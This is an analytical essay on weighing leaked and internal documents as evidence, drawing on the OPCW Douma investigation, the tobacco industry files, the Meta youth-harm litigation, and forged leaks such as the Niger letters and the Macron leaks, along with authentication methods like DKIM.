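Another email that WikiLeaks published is harder to excuse. On 28 February 2019, the day before the report came out, a senior official told staff to take the engineering assessment out of the OPCW's document registry and remove all traces of it. The reason may have been bureaucratic, such as a personal paper filed in the wrong archive. But deleting the record of an objection makes it much harder for a verifier to show later that it considered the objection.

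### The inquiry into the two inspectors

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men Inspectors A and B. Outside investigators, directed by the OPCW's deputy head, interviewed 29 people. Both inspectors refused to cooperate.

Inspector A wrote the engineering assessment. He worked at the fact-finding team's command post in Damascus but was not a member of the team. He helped take samples at a hospital, take measurements at one other location, and process the cylinders. He stopped supporting the team seven months before the final report, and he did not have access to all of its witness interviews, laboratory results and expert assessments. The team leader told him not to contact outsiders, but he went to university professors, told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing highly confidential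 material.

Inspector B belonged to the team and helped draft the interim report, but he never left the command post because he had not completed the training for field work. After raising concerns about the draft, he confirmed in writing that he agreed with the version the OPCW released. He left the organisation at the end of August 2018. The inquiry found that both men had broken confidentiality rules, but it had too little evidence to say that either had sent the assessment to the website.

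According to the OPCW, the team did most of its analysis in the seven months after the two men's involvement ended. This answers their dissent about the cylinders better than their dissent about the chemistry. The team consulted outside engineering experts only in late 2018, though Inspector A had worked on the cylinders and could speak at first hand about their condition. The laboratories, however, returned their first results on 22 May 2018, while Inspector B was still there, and those results covered 31 of the 44 samples sent for analysis.

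Inspector B's written agreement to the interim report does not show that the inspector believed an attack had taken place. The report reached no conclusion on that question, so an inspector with doubts could honestly have agreed to it.

The Daily Herald (2020) reported that Arias said the two were "not whistle-blowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Their supporters answered that the inquiry had ignored the content of the leaks, an argument Antiwar.com made in *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020). They were right about that, because the inquiry could show that Inspector A had misled the professors but not that the professors' calculations were wrong.

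One of the dissenting inspectors also rejected the word "whistleblower", though for a different reason. According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said he still held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter. He also said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred". His statement is first-hand evidence of his own doubts, but he was also speaking for colleagues, most of whom have said nothing in public.

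The existence of a dissenter is weak evidence that a finding is wrong. Suppose each of the nine inspectors on the fact-finding team had a 10% chance of objecting to a correct conclusion and a 30% chance of objecting to a wrong one.

chance of at least one objection if the conclusion is wrong: 1 − 0.7⁹ = 0.96

chance of at least one if it is right: 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61

The likelihood ratio is about 1.6. Two or more objections would raise it to about 3.6 only if the inspectors had reached their conclusions independently, but Inspector B knew of Inspector A's assessment before it was public. Whether the objections are sound matters far more.

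### The chemistry in the 2023 report

In June 2018 member states told the OPCW to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its new investigation team took up Douma in 2021. The OPCW (2023) reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof had killed 43 people. The OPCW's member states, not the team, decide whether to declare Syria in breach of the convention.

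Its main chemical argument concerns phenols, ring-shaped molecules to which chlorine atoms attach one at a time. A fourth chlorine atom is very hard to add. Bleach can produce the form with three, trichlorophenol, but the team's chemist found no scientific record of bleach adding the fourth. Adding it takes concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found the form with four, tetrachlorophenol, in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder. They also found it in the other building, on a pillow cover and in paint from the wall behind the bed. Some pesticides contain tetrachlorophenol as an impurity, but the samples did not contain those pesticides' main ingredient.

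The conifer wood was also more informative than it had seemed in 2019. Samples from the basement of the first building and the bed in the second contained both bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, and the chemist said that chlorine gas was the only single substance that would produce the two together. Someone faking this would have had to apply hydrochloric acid and bleach separately, rinse the wood thoroughly in between, know about a chemical signature that scientists had not yet described, and guess which pieces the inspectors would take.

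This evidence has weak points. A third party collected the concrete containing tetrachlorophenol on 8 April 2018, and it reached an OPCW laboratory only in July. The OPCW says it could reconstruct who had held the sample in between. Its own inspectors collected the pillow cover and the paint, but those came from the building where nobody died.

A less noticed difficulty is that the OPCW's 2019 report recorded tetrachlorophenol in dust from the tunnel leading to the hospital, along with traces of farm and household pesticides. No cylinder fell in the tunnel. Some casualties said they had breathed gas at its entrance, but the gas would hardly have been very concentrated by then. The 2023 chemical analysis covers only the two buildings and does not discuss this sample. One sample does not outweigh the rest of the chemical evidence, but a sceptical colleague would have asked about it.

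### How the cylinders got there

The steel bars in the roof terrace bent inwards, so whatever made the hole came from above. The OPCW's ballistics expert calculated that a cylinder would need to hit the concrete at about 30 metres per second to break through, and at a vertical speed of 55 metres per second to make a crater like the one in the photographs. The height of fall that produces a given speed, ignoring air resistance, is

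height = speed² ÷ (2 × 9.8)

This gives about 46 metres for the lower speed and 154 metres for the higher. The OPCW also commissioned drop tests from 16 metres, the height of the tallest neighbouring building above the hole at the bedroom site. A cylinder falling that far reaches only about 18 metres per second, so it is unlikely that someone made the hole in the terrace by pushing a cylinder off a nearby roof.

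The calculation does not exclude Inspector A's explanation, because somebody could have put a cylinder next to a hole that a shell had already made, but other evidence counts against it. The OPCW found no pattern of fragments on the terrace walls to suggest an explosion at the crater. The cylinder's paint had a grid of marks matching a metal mesh on the terrace, and its valve had snapped off. A video from about an hour after the attack appears to show frost on the cylinder, and the frost had gone by the next day. Frost forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly, so the cylinder was probably not an empty prop that somebody had carried upstairs.

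Together, the frost and the chemistry make a harmless staging very hard to believe. If concentrated chlorine filled a building full of people, there was a chemical attack, however the cylinder got onto the roof. So if Inspector A was right about the cylinders, the 2019 finding would still stand, but the case against the Syrian air force would fail.

The 2023 experts had to work mainly from photographs, measurements and old samples. Syria refused them access to the sites. It had told the OPCW in 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders in a secure place, but in July 2021 it reported that an airstrike had destroyed them. Before the inspectors first arrived, people had also turned over the cylinder on the terrace and removed most of the metal frame that had apparently held it. The OPCW judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

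Since the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma have told the news agency AFP that its officials forced them to deny the attack. Their accounts support the OPCW's earlier statement that it had reliable indications of threats against medical staff, and they weaken the denials, but they don't show how the cylinders arrived. Flight orders from Dumayr, the airbase the OPCW named, or testimony from a helicopter crew would bear directly on that.

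### Authentic papers and an unfinished picture

The inspectors did write the leaked documents, and the OPCW itself attributes the engineering assessment to Inspector A. But the OPCW also complains that the assessment looks like an official report of the fact-finding mission, when it was one man's unauthorised work. Confirming who wrote a leaked document therefore doesn't establish that it has the official status its title page suggests.

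The leaked email and engineering assessment did not represent the completed investigation. The email criticised a draft from June 2018, when eight months of work remained. The engineering assessment looks like the latest word on the cylinders because Inspector A finished it just before the official report, but Inspector A did so without the outside experts' studies. Readers who saw only the leaks lacked context, as did the public when it had heard only half of Hussein Kamel's testimony.

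The final conclusion was probably right. There is a strong case that somebody used chlorine as a weapon. The case that it came from a helicopter is good, but less secure because the cylinders are gone. This judgement depends mostly on evidence the OPCW published in 2023. A careful outsider in 2019 had less evidence and could reasonably have been less sure.

### Answering dissent before publication

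The OPCW answered its critics, but mostly after its report came out. It sent written replies to Syrian and Russian objections at least two months later (OPCW, 2019). The Syrian Mission to the OPCW (2020) then submitted a new list of questions about the inquiry into the inspectors and asked for the answers to be made public.

The *Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* fairly criticised the 2019 report for considering no competing explanation and for merging the witnesses' accounts into one without analysing the discrepancies. The 2023 team set out the staging theories one by one and tested them, and it listed Inspector A's assessment among the material it had considered. Only time and secrecy prevented the 2019 team from doing a shorter version of this. The three expert studies behind the original finding were still unpublished in 2023, so outsiders had to compare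 Inspector A's detailed arguments with a summary.

A verifier can handle dissent better without much extra work. Before publication, anyone who has worked on the evidence should be able to file a signed objection that states what material they have seen. Someone outside the team should ask the experts whose work it disputes to respond, then answer the objection in writing by a fixed date. If the disagreement remains, the report should describe it and include the reply, leaving out anything that would endanger a witness. American intelligence estimates have long included dissents from individual agencies.

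The main objection is that an accused state will quote the dissent. It will, but it will also quote a leaked dissent, which comes without the reply. A state could also plant an inspector to object to everything, which is a good reason for the deadline and for requiring technical arguments. No procedure would have satisfied Russia, which maintained that the OPCW had no authority to identify culprits, but this one could still have helped undecided governments and readers. The OPCW could show that Inspector B had accepted the interim report because he had done so in writing, and a dated reply to Inspector A would have been just as useful in May 2019.

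## Tobacco and social media documents as proof of corporate knowledge

The leaked Douma papers came from a file that nobody outside the OPCW could read in full. When papers leak from a company, a court can sometimes order the company to hand over the rest. American courts did this to the tobacco industry in the 1990s and more recently to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The files were strong evidence of what people inside the companies knew, but whether the companies had caused harm, and whether any such harm was illegal, were separate questions.

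### Four thousand pages from Brown & Williamson

Merrell Williams worked as a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco. He photocopied some of the company's internal papers and smuggled out the copies. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, who studied smoking at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of about 4,000 pages from a sender who used the name "Mr. Butts".

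Glantz gave the papers to the university library. Brown & Williamson said somebody had stolen them from its files and, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents*, sued to have them permanently removed from the library. The suit failed. It also all but confirmed that the papers were authentic, since the company could hardly call them forgeries after claiming they were stolen from its files.

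The collection was far from complete, however. It held papers from one company, and somebody had picked them because they were damning. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a medical journal's series on the collection, also drew on other material, including documents from Congress and the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. Papers obtained by separate routes are harder to dismiss as forgeries when they are consistent with each other. But most of these still came from the same corporate group, so they were weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

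### Wigand's testimony

Jeffrey Wigand could describe from experience the kind of work that such papers recorded. He had been Brown & Williamson's vice-president for research and development until the company fired him in 1993, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. AI companies have also used such agreements. In November 1995 Brown & Williamson sued him for theft, fraud and breach of contract because he had given an interview to CBS. The Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that CBS had not broadcast the interview.

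A Kentucky judge then ordered Wigand not to testify in Mississippi, where the attorney general was suing cigarette makers over the cost of smoking-related illness. A Mississippi court ordered him to testify, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995). He testified at the end of November, and the Mississippi judge sealed his testimony, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995).

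The public learned of Wigand's testimony only after the Wall Street Journal obtained and published it in January 1996. 60 Minutes then ran its interview with him and told viewers that CBS management had held it back for fear of being sued for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. The agreement delayed the evidence by months, but it was little help in judging whether the evidence was true. Brown & Williamson would probably have sued him whether he was honest or lying, because it had trade secrets to protect and was in a bad-tempered dispute with him as a former executive.

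Wigand's sworn testimony deserved more weight than the interview because he risked prosecution for perjury if he lied, and the other side's lawyers could challenge him. A PBS profile of him calls the testimony the most important single piece of evidence from inside the industry. But according to Legal Newsline, he said in 1995 that the company put rat poison in pipe tobacco, and years later he qualified the statement under oath. The additive was coumarin, a flavouring chemically related to some rat poisons. He was in a good position to know what went into the tobacco, but "rat poison" was his own description. The lawsuits against him ended with a national agreement between the industry and the states in June 1997.

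### Why the full files made the leak stronger

Minnesota and other states that sued the tobacco industry forced it to hand over millions of pages of documents. Settlements in 1998 then required the companies to keep these documents on public websites until 2010. Glantz told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the companies must have worked to make the sites so hard to use. UCSF built its own searchable archive, which has since added documents from other industries and held about 136.5 million pages by May 2025 (Glantz, 2025, *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*).

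Searching all of a company's documents is valuable because a leaker can find damning pages in almost any large organisation. Suppose an honest company and a dishonest one have 4 million pages each. The honest company has 40 pages that look damning by themselves, because somebody was joking, exaggerating or badly informed, while the dishonest company has 2,000 that look damning.

damning pages in the honest company: 4,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 40

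damning pages in the dishonest company: 4,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2,000

Suppose two companies each have at least twenty incriminating pages in their files, but one has far more. Twenty leaked pages would be weak evidence of which kind of company they came from, because a leaker could find that many at either. Someone who can search the whole file can count the rest, look for the reply to a memo, find out who received it, and check whether a later version corrected it. The tobacco files worked in the same way. Once readers found similar papers at Brown & Williamson's competitors, it was hard to describe the leaked ones as the private thoughts of a few people at that company.

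Even an archive of millions of pages can be incomplete. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a court punished Philip Morris in July 2004 for destroying evidence and found that eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had broken the rules for preserving documents. So if a memo isn't found in a company's files, that is only modest evidence that nobody wrote it, and weaker evidence if the company has deleted email.

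### Three documents and the judgment of 2006

The US government sued the big tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, claiming that they had run a long scheme to defraud smokers. Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case for nine months without a jury. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), is more than 1,600 pages long and relies mostly on the companies' own documents.

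One of the best-known tobacco documents is a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, who wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The memo proves that a senior officer believed nicotine was addictive decades before the industry publicly admitted it, but it doesn't prove that nicotine is addictive, since Yeaman was a lawyer repeating what he had learned from scientists.

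A 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal contains the sentence "Doubt is our product", meaning doubt about the evidence that smoking causes disease. The proposal shows what someone in the company wanted to achieve, but not that the industry carried out such a plan. The evidence for that comes from the industry's advertisements and press statements.

In 1984 a researcher at R.J. Reynolds called younger adults the only source of "replacement smokers", people to take the place of those who quit or died. Her report explains why the company wanted young customers. But it covered people aged 18 to 24, so it did not by itself prove that Reynolds pursued children, and the judge needed further marketing records to reach that conclusion.

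The fraud consisted largely of public statements, including denials that smoking was addictive or deadly. A false statement is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true, and the documents provided the evidence that the companies knew. Kessler wrote that the companies still did "not admit the serious effects of smoking which they recognized internally decades ago", as CNNMoney (2006) reported. The evidence that smoking kills people came from medical research and did not depend on whistleblowers.

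Kessler cleared Liggett, a smaller company that had broken with the other defendants in the 1990s, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009, citing "volumes of evidence" of what the executives knew (quoted in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026).

### Why a company's own words count against it

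Under the rule against hearsay, courts are normally reluctant to accept a statement made outside the courtroom as proof that it is true. They want the speaker to testify in person, so that the other side can ask how she knows and whether she has a grudge.

US courts do not apply the hearsay rule to a statement by one side when the other side uses it as evidence. Because a company speaks through people, its statements include what employees said or wrote about matters within their jobs while they worked there. These statements count even if they were not embarrassing when they were made. The company does not need a chance to cross-examine itself, and it can call the employee who wrote a memo to explain what she meant. International courts have their own approach to admissions by states.

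An engineer's message about her own project could therefore be evidence against her employer even if she never testified. Her comments to a journalist after resigning would not count as the company's statement, so a lawyer who wanted to use them as proof would normally have to call her as a witness.

Admitting a document means only that the judge or jury may consider it. The company can still argue that the author was wrong. Under the federal rules, it can also insist that the court consider the rest of the document, or a related one, if reading the quoted part alone would be unfair. Newspaper readers have no similar way to get the missing context. A company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers normally stay out of court, unless it was using the lawyers' help to commit a crime or fraud.

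### What Facebook asked teenage girls

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them in September 2021. Some of the documents concerned research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* recounts that this research included focus groups, teenagers' diaries, and surveys, some with tens of thousands of respondents. The most quoted line, from a 2019 slide, was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

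The percentages are easier to judge next to the people they describe:

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Teenage girls, about times when they felt bad about their bodies | 32% said Instagram made them feel worse |
| Teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts | 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram |
| Teenage girls, about eating disorders | 17% said Instagram made theirs worse |
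| Teenage girls in a survey of over 50,000 people in ten countries | 48% often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram |

Facebook replied that people had taken the slides out of context, and it published two sets of them with its own notes. It said the slide about one in three girls should have referred only to girls who already had body image problems. It also said that on eleven of twelve issues, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who were struggling reported that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. It pointed out that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it was designed to measure cause and effect.

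Critics answered that a favourable average can hide serious harm to a minority, and they pointed to the larger surveys. Academics asked the company to release the underlying data so that others could check its interpretation. Facebook had added notes to the slides but had not released most of the data.

The choice of denominator changes the percentage but not the number of people affected. Suppose one teenage user in ten has had suicidal thoughts, and 6% of that group trace those thoughts to Instagram. That is 0.6% of all teenage users, which sounds much less alarming than 6%, but in a country with 10 million teenage users it is 60,000 people.

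Facebook was right about the slide's title and about cause and effect. A girl who already feels bad may spend more time on Instagram for that reason, and she may blame the app for something that started at school. These objections weaken the slides as evidence of what Instagram did to girls, but much less as evidence of what Facebook's staff had been telling one another since 2019. In May 2021 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers were "quite small". The slides make that sound evasive, but they don't prove that he lied, because an effect can be small on average and still bad for a third of the girls who feel worst about their bodies.

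### Internal research in the trials of 2026

According to Chambers, school districts that sued social media companies used Haugen's documents the way states had used the tobacco papers. The first lawsuit by a young user to go to trial reached a Los Angeles jury in early 2026. The plaintiff, Kaley, then 20, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

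Her lawyers had much more than Haugen's papers, because they could demand internal files from the companies. One Meta document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." A 2015 review found four million children under 13 on Instagram, which does not allow them.

In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million, plus $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors voted 10 to 2 that the companies had been negligent and had harmed her, the Daily Journal reported. Hindustan Times wrote that they relied heavily on internal documents. That is plausible, but jurors don't give reasons for their verdict, and these jurors also heard from witnesses.

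Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found enough evidence that Instagram's design was "a substantial factor causing Plaintiff's harms", according to a passage quoted by the Social Media Victims Law Center, whose client won the case. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and Google said it would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Meta's argument depends largely on free speech and on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Meta could win on those grounds without showing that anyone had misread the documents.

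In March, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta decided that the company had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. In August, after a second trial, this one without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found in a written ruling that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, and Meta said it would appeal.

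The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) uses Meta's documents mostly to establish how the company's products worked and what it knew. A May 2020 presentation described how teenagers' immature brains make them "very vulnerable" to emotion, novelty and reward. A June 2019 internal document reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". An August 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

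For the claim that social media had damaged young people's mental health, he relied mainly on outside sources, including doctors, state health surveys and Zachary Ward, an expert witness who analysed the survey data while allowing for some other causes. Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11-to-17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. But the estimate covers all social media, and the judge acknowledged that Meta shares responsibility with companies such as Snapchat and TikTok.

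Many other cases have ended without a finding. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Meta still denies wrongdoing, and DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026) notes that the deal sets no legal precedent. In the autumn, Meta and Snap also settled with two more young plaintiffs in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling before trial can keep insider documents out of public view. A company may pay a large settlement to avoid the risk of losing, bad publicity, or both, so an investigator should not treat the payment as an admission.

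### Knowledge, harm and the forbidden act

A lawyer who quotes a memo about danger may be trying to prove that the company knew of a risk, that the risk caused harm, or that the company committed a forbidden act. A memo can be nearly conclusive evidence that the company knew of the risk and still be weak evidence that the risk caused harm. Neither knowledge nor harm proves a forbidden act unless the rule makes it part of the offence.

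Staff can worry about a risk that turns out to be small, and a company can hurt people without anyone inside noticing, so knowledge and harm have to be proved separately. The distinction is easy to miss because people get angry when they learn that a company knew about a risk. A juror who reads that Meta's staff worried about addiction may feel that the rest of the case is already proved.

The tobacco companies publicly denied the dangers of their products, so the hidden fact was what they knew. When an AI company crosses a red line, the hidden fact will often be the act itself. If a company secretly supplies a prohibited model, for example, a delivery record would be much more useful evidence than a memo in which staff discuss the risks.

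What a company knew can still help show that it crossed a red line if the rule depends on what the company could foresee, as the EU's ban on systems that make intimate images does. In that case, an internal test report like the engineer's helps to prove part of the breach itself.

### Which internal documents deserve most weight

When the question is whether a company did something forbidden, the following order is a sensible default, from strongest to weakest:

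| Document | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Somebody with authority approved an action | Staff may not have carried it out |
| Test result | What a product did under stated conditions | The method or sample may be poor |
| Chat message | What somebody was doing or had heard that day | Jokes, jargon, guesses and missing replies |
| Draft | What an author considered telling others | Nobody may have approved it |
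| Employee opinion | Somebody held or raised a concern | The author may be wrong or know little |

A decision record comes first because it connects a person with authority to a specific act, but other evidence is still needed to show what happened next. According to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, Reuters described Meta documents in 2025 that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Such a rule is strong evidence of what the company allowed, but only chat logs could show how often these conversations took place.

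Test results are better evidence than opinions because others can repeat the test, but the reader needs to know what the testers counted. The 26% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Meta identified a "groomer" and how many teenagers its system recommended to other users.

A serious objection to using a company's test results against it is that managers may stop paying for research if it can become the best evidence in a lawsuit. Courts can reduce this risk by giving a company credit for finding a problem, telling the people affected and fixing it. Ignoring the research would be worse, because a company could then learn of a danger and do nothing without legal consequences.

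Chat messages vary more in their value as evidence than any other type of document. In October 2020 a Meta employee wrote in a chat that the "People You May Know" feature caused 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors. If the employee was copying the number from a study, an investigator should find the study and rely on it. If the employee was guessing, the message is only an opinion. But a message saying "I have just sent the client the password", written by the person whose job was to send it, may be better evidence that the password was sent than a formal approval signed a week earlier.

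Drafts are most useful when compared with the final version. If a company removes a warning about a danger before publication, the change suggests that someone knew about the danger and chose not to disclose it. The change may also mean that a reviewer found a mistake, which could explain the shift from "probable" to "possible" in the OPCW's account of the Douma cylinders. The investigator therefore needs the comments made between the draft and the final version.

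Opinions are the weakest evidence that an act took place. Chambers reports that Meta employees often compared social media with tobacco in internal documents. The comparison shows that they were uneasy, and perhaps that managers had been warned, but it is not evidence of what Instagram did to its users. An opinion is more useful if its author says what she saw, because an investigator can then look for the same thing.

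## Forged, altered and machine-made documents

A decision record is strong evidence only if it is genuine. Courts had little trouble authenticating the tobacco and Meta papers, partly because the companies had handed most of them over. A document that an insider smuggles out of an AI company lacks that assurance, and forgers have fooled governments with much less effort than faking such a document would take.

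### The Niger letters

The forgeries that the IAEA exposed in 2003 purported to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. American intelligence reports gave the amount as 500 tons of yellowcake, which is lightly processed uranium ore. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA first reported the supposed deal in October 2001, based on information from a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's. A second report, in February 2002, included the supposed "verbatim text" of the agreement.

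In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave copies of the letters to the American embassy in Rome. A State Department analyst thought one of the stamps looked odd. He also read a companion paper that came from the same source and looked similar. It described a military campaign against the world powers, run by Niger's embassy in Rome, in which Iraq and Iran were supposedly allies despite being bitter enemies. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, he called this "completely implausible" and suspected the whole set of documents.

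Some of the errors were crude. CNN (2003) reported that the signature of Niger's president looked "childlike" and clearly wasn't his. Another letter, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and had the signature of a man who had left the foreign ministry 14 years earlier. The Independent mentions a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier, so the two reports either disagree about the date or refer to different men.

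The IAEA asked Washington for its evidence in December 2002 and received it on 4 February 2003. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's nuclear inspections in Iraq, was then travelling almost constantly. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, he recalls that it was "obvious that these documents were wrong" once he could sit down with them for a couple of hours. The agency also compared their format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government, according to VOA. It questioned Iraqi officials and consulted outside experts. It told the Americans on 3 March that the letters were forgeries, and told the Security Council four days later.

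The United States had not vouched for the letters when it handed them over. CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) points out that it had expressed concern about their veracity. But a week before the handover President Bush had told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. (British officials have maintained that they had other intelligence for this. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.)

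One reason nobody stopped the letters earlier is that the CIA began with another service's account of them, which did not show the childlike signature. Even after copies reached Rome, the CIA's weapons analysts did not learn until mid-January 2003 that other agencies had them. A Senate committee faulted the CIA for failing to obtain and examine the letters until long after they became available, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. The State Department's analysts already doubted the letters in October 2002, but the CIA kept reporting that Iraq was trying to get uranium from Africa. Baute thinks that people shaped their analysis to please their superiors. He did not work in those services, but the history of Curveball makes his explanation easy to believe.

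The letters also seemed to have independent support. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. The United States did not learn until 4 March 2003 that the French had relied on the same forgeries.

### False pages among real ones

A forger who starts with genuine documents has far fewer chances to make mistakes. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes how somebody altered material stolen from David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Russian government. In October 2016 Satter typed his password into a fake Google page, and somebody stole his emails. Two weeks later the pro-Russian group CyberBerkut published several of his documents.

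Most of the documents showed no sign of tampering, but somebody had altered a report by Satter about an investigative journalism project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that the American government funds. His original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty. The published version listed 24 and left out references to Radio Liberty, so that the project looked like a secret campaign across many news outlets. Nearly all the added articles were real, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A reader who looked them up would have found them, and might have taken that as confirmation of the false claim that Satter's project had paid for them.

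Citizen Lab calls this a tainted leak, meaning false information planted in a larger set of genuine stolen data. It found the same method in papers stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-giving organisation. CyberBerkut had published altered versions in which the foundations appeared to fund Navalny, and the forger had put a sum of money in a column meant for dates. Another website, DC Leaks, later published the same papers without the changes. The Open Society Foundations help to fund Citizen Lab's research, but readers did not have to trust either organisation because they could compare the two versions themselves.

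Satter's case was harder because the genuine report was not public. The forgery was meant to discredit Navalny, who did not have the original and could not have shown which lines were false. Satter gave Citizen Lab his copy, but a victim with more sensitive papers might refuse.

Hack-and-leak operations, in which hackers steal documents and publish them to harm their owner, make it easy to hide such changes. On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, hackers published 15 gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Jeangène Vilmer (2019) reports in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* that the hackers found nothing incriminating and altered some messages to suggest that Macron used cocaine. The Intercept (2017) describes an obvious fake, a receipt purporting to show that an elderly politician had ordered illegal drugs under his own name to his office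 in parliament.

The hackers also misled readers by mislabeling unaltered documents. They named one folder "Macron_201705", as if it held his papers from that month, but it held files from 2002 about a SIM card manufacturer and a businessman. Macron was a student then and had nothing to do with either. Some readers concluded that he was arming the Islamic State.

Macron's staff said they had planted fakes of their own in accounts they expected the hackers to break into, to waste the hackers' time. After a year of work, one journalist estimated that about 80% of the material was genuine. *The Macron Leaks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a few poor forgeries helped discredit the entire operation. It also helped that the files appeared just before a legal ban on campaigning and that the electoral authority asked the media not to spread them. If a bad fake can discredit the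 genuine documents around it, someone who wants to protect an accused company has a reason to slip one into a leak.

A forger needs to fabricate only the page that people will quote. WikiLeaks was right when it wrote, on the night of the leak, that it was "not economically feasible to fabricate the whole", but that doesn't rule out a few altered documents. Checking a random sample can miss them too. If 10 of 1,000 leaked documents are altered and a reporter compares 50 at random with the originals, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will include none of the altered ones.

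chance that all 50 are genuine: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6

The reporter would probably find nothing wrong and might then trust the rest. It is better to begin with the most damaging document, since that is the one a forger would have faked or altered.

### What each check can establish

The best check is to compare the document with an original, but both sides have to accept that original. If the accused company holds it, the company could have edited it, so other copies help. A message sent to twelve people may survive in their accounts, in backups and on the phone of someone who has since left the company.

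A custody record lists who has held an item and when. It cannot protect the item from changes made before the record began. Citizen Lab could not find out who had handled Satter's report between his inbox and CyberBerkut's website, and even the most careful custody record started after the report appeared there would have preserved a forgery.

Metadata is information a file carries about itself, such as when it was last changed and which device made it. Two days before the main Macron leak, somebody posted papers that supposedly showed he had an offshore bank account. Bivol, a Bulgarian investigative site, found that the files' metadata showed they were last modified that same morning and had been scanned on two professional machines, one costing about $30,000 and the other over $100,000. It concluded that the forgers had access to the equipment of a large company or institution. Bivol admitted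 that somebody might have faked the metadata, but said that this too would be a sign of professionals. That inference is poor because free software can change a file's metadata in minutes. Le Monde later concluded that the papers probably came from American neo-Nazi circles.

Some emails can be checked for changes using a system called DKIM. The sender's mail server uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message, and anyone can check that signature with a public key that the sender's organisation posts online. If somebody changes a word in the signed text, the check fails. WikiLeaks used DKIM to verify 21,075 of the nearly 72,000 Macron emails in its searchable archive. The rest may still be genuine, since some servers don't sign messages and organisations remove old keys.

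A valid DKIM signature shows that a server with the organisation's key signed the email. It does not show who wrote the email, and someone who had broken into a manager's account could send one that passes the check. The signature is also reliable evidence only if the key has stayed secret. The cryptographer Matthew Green has urged email providers to publish their old keys so that thieves can no longer prove stolen emails genuine. Workplace chat systems generally offer outsiders no comparable signature.

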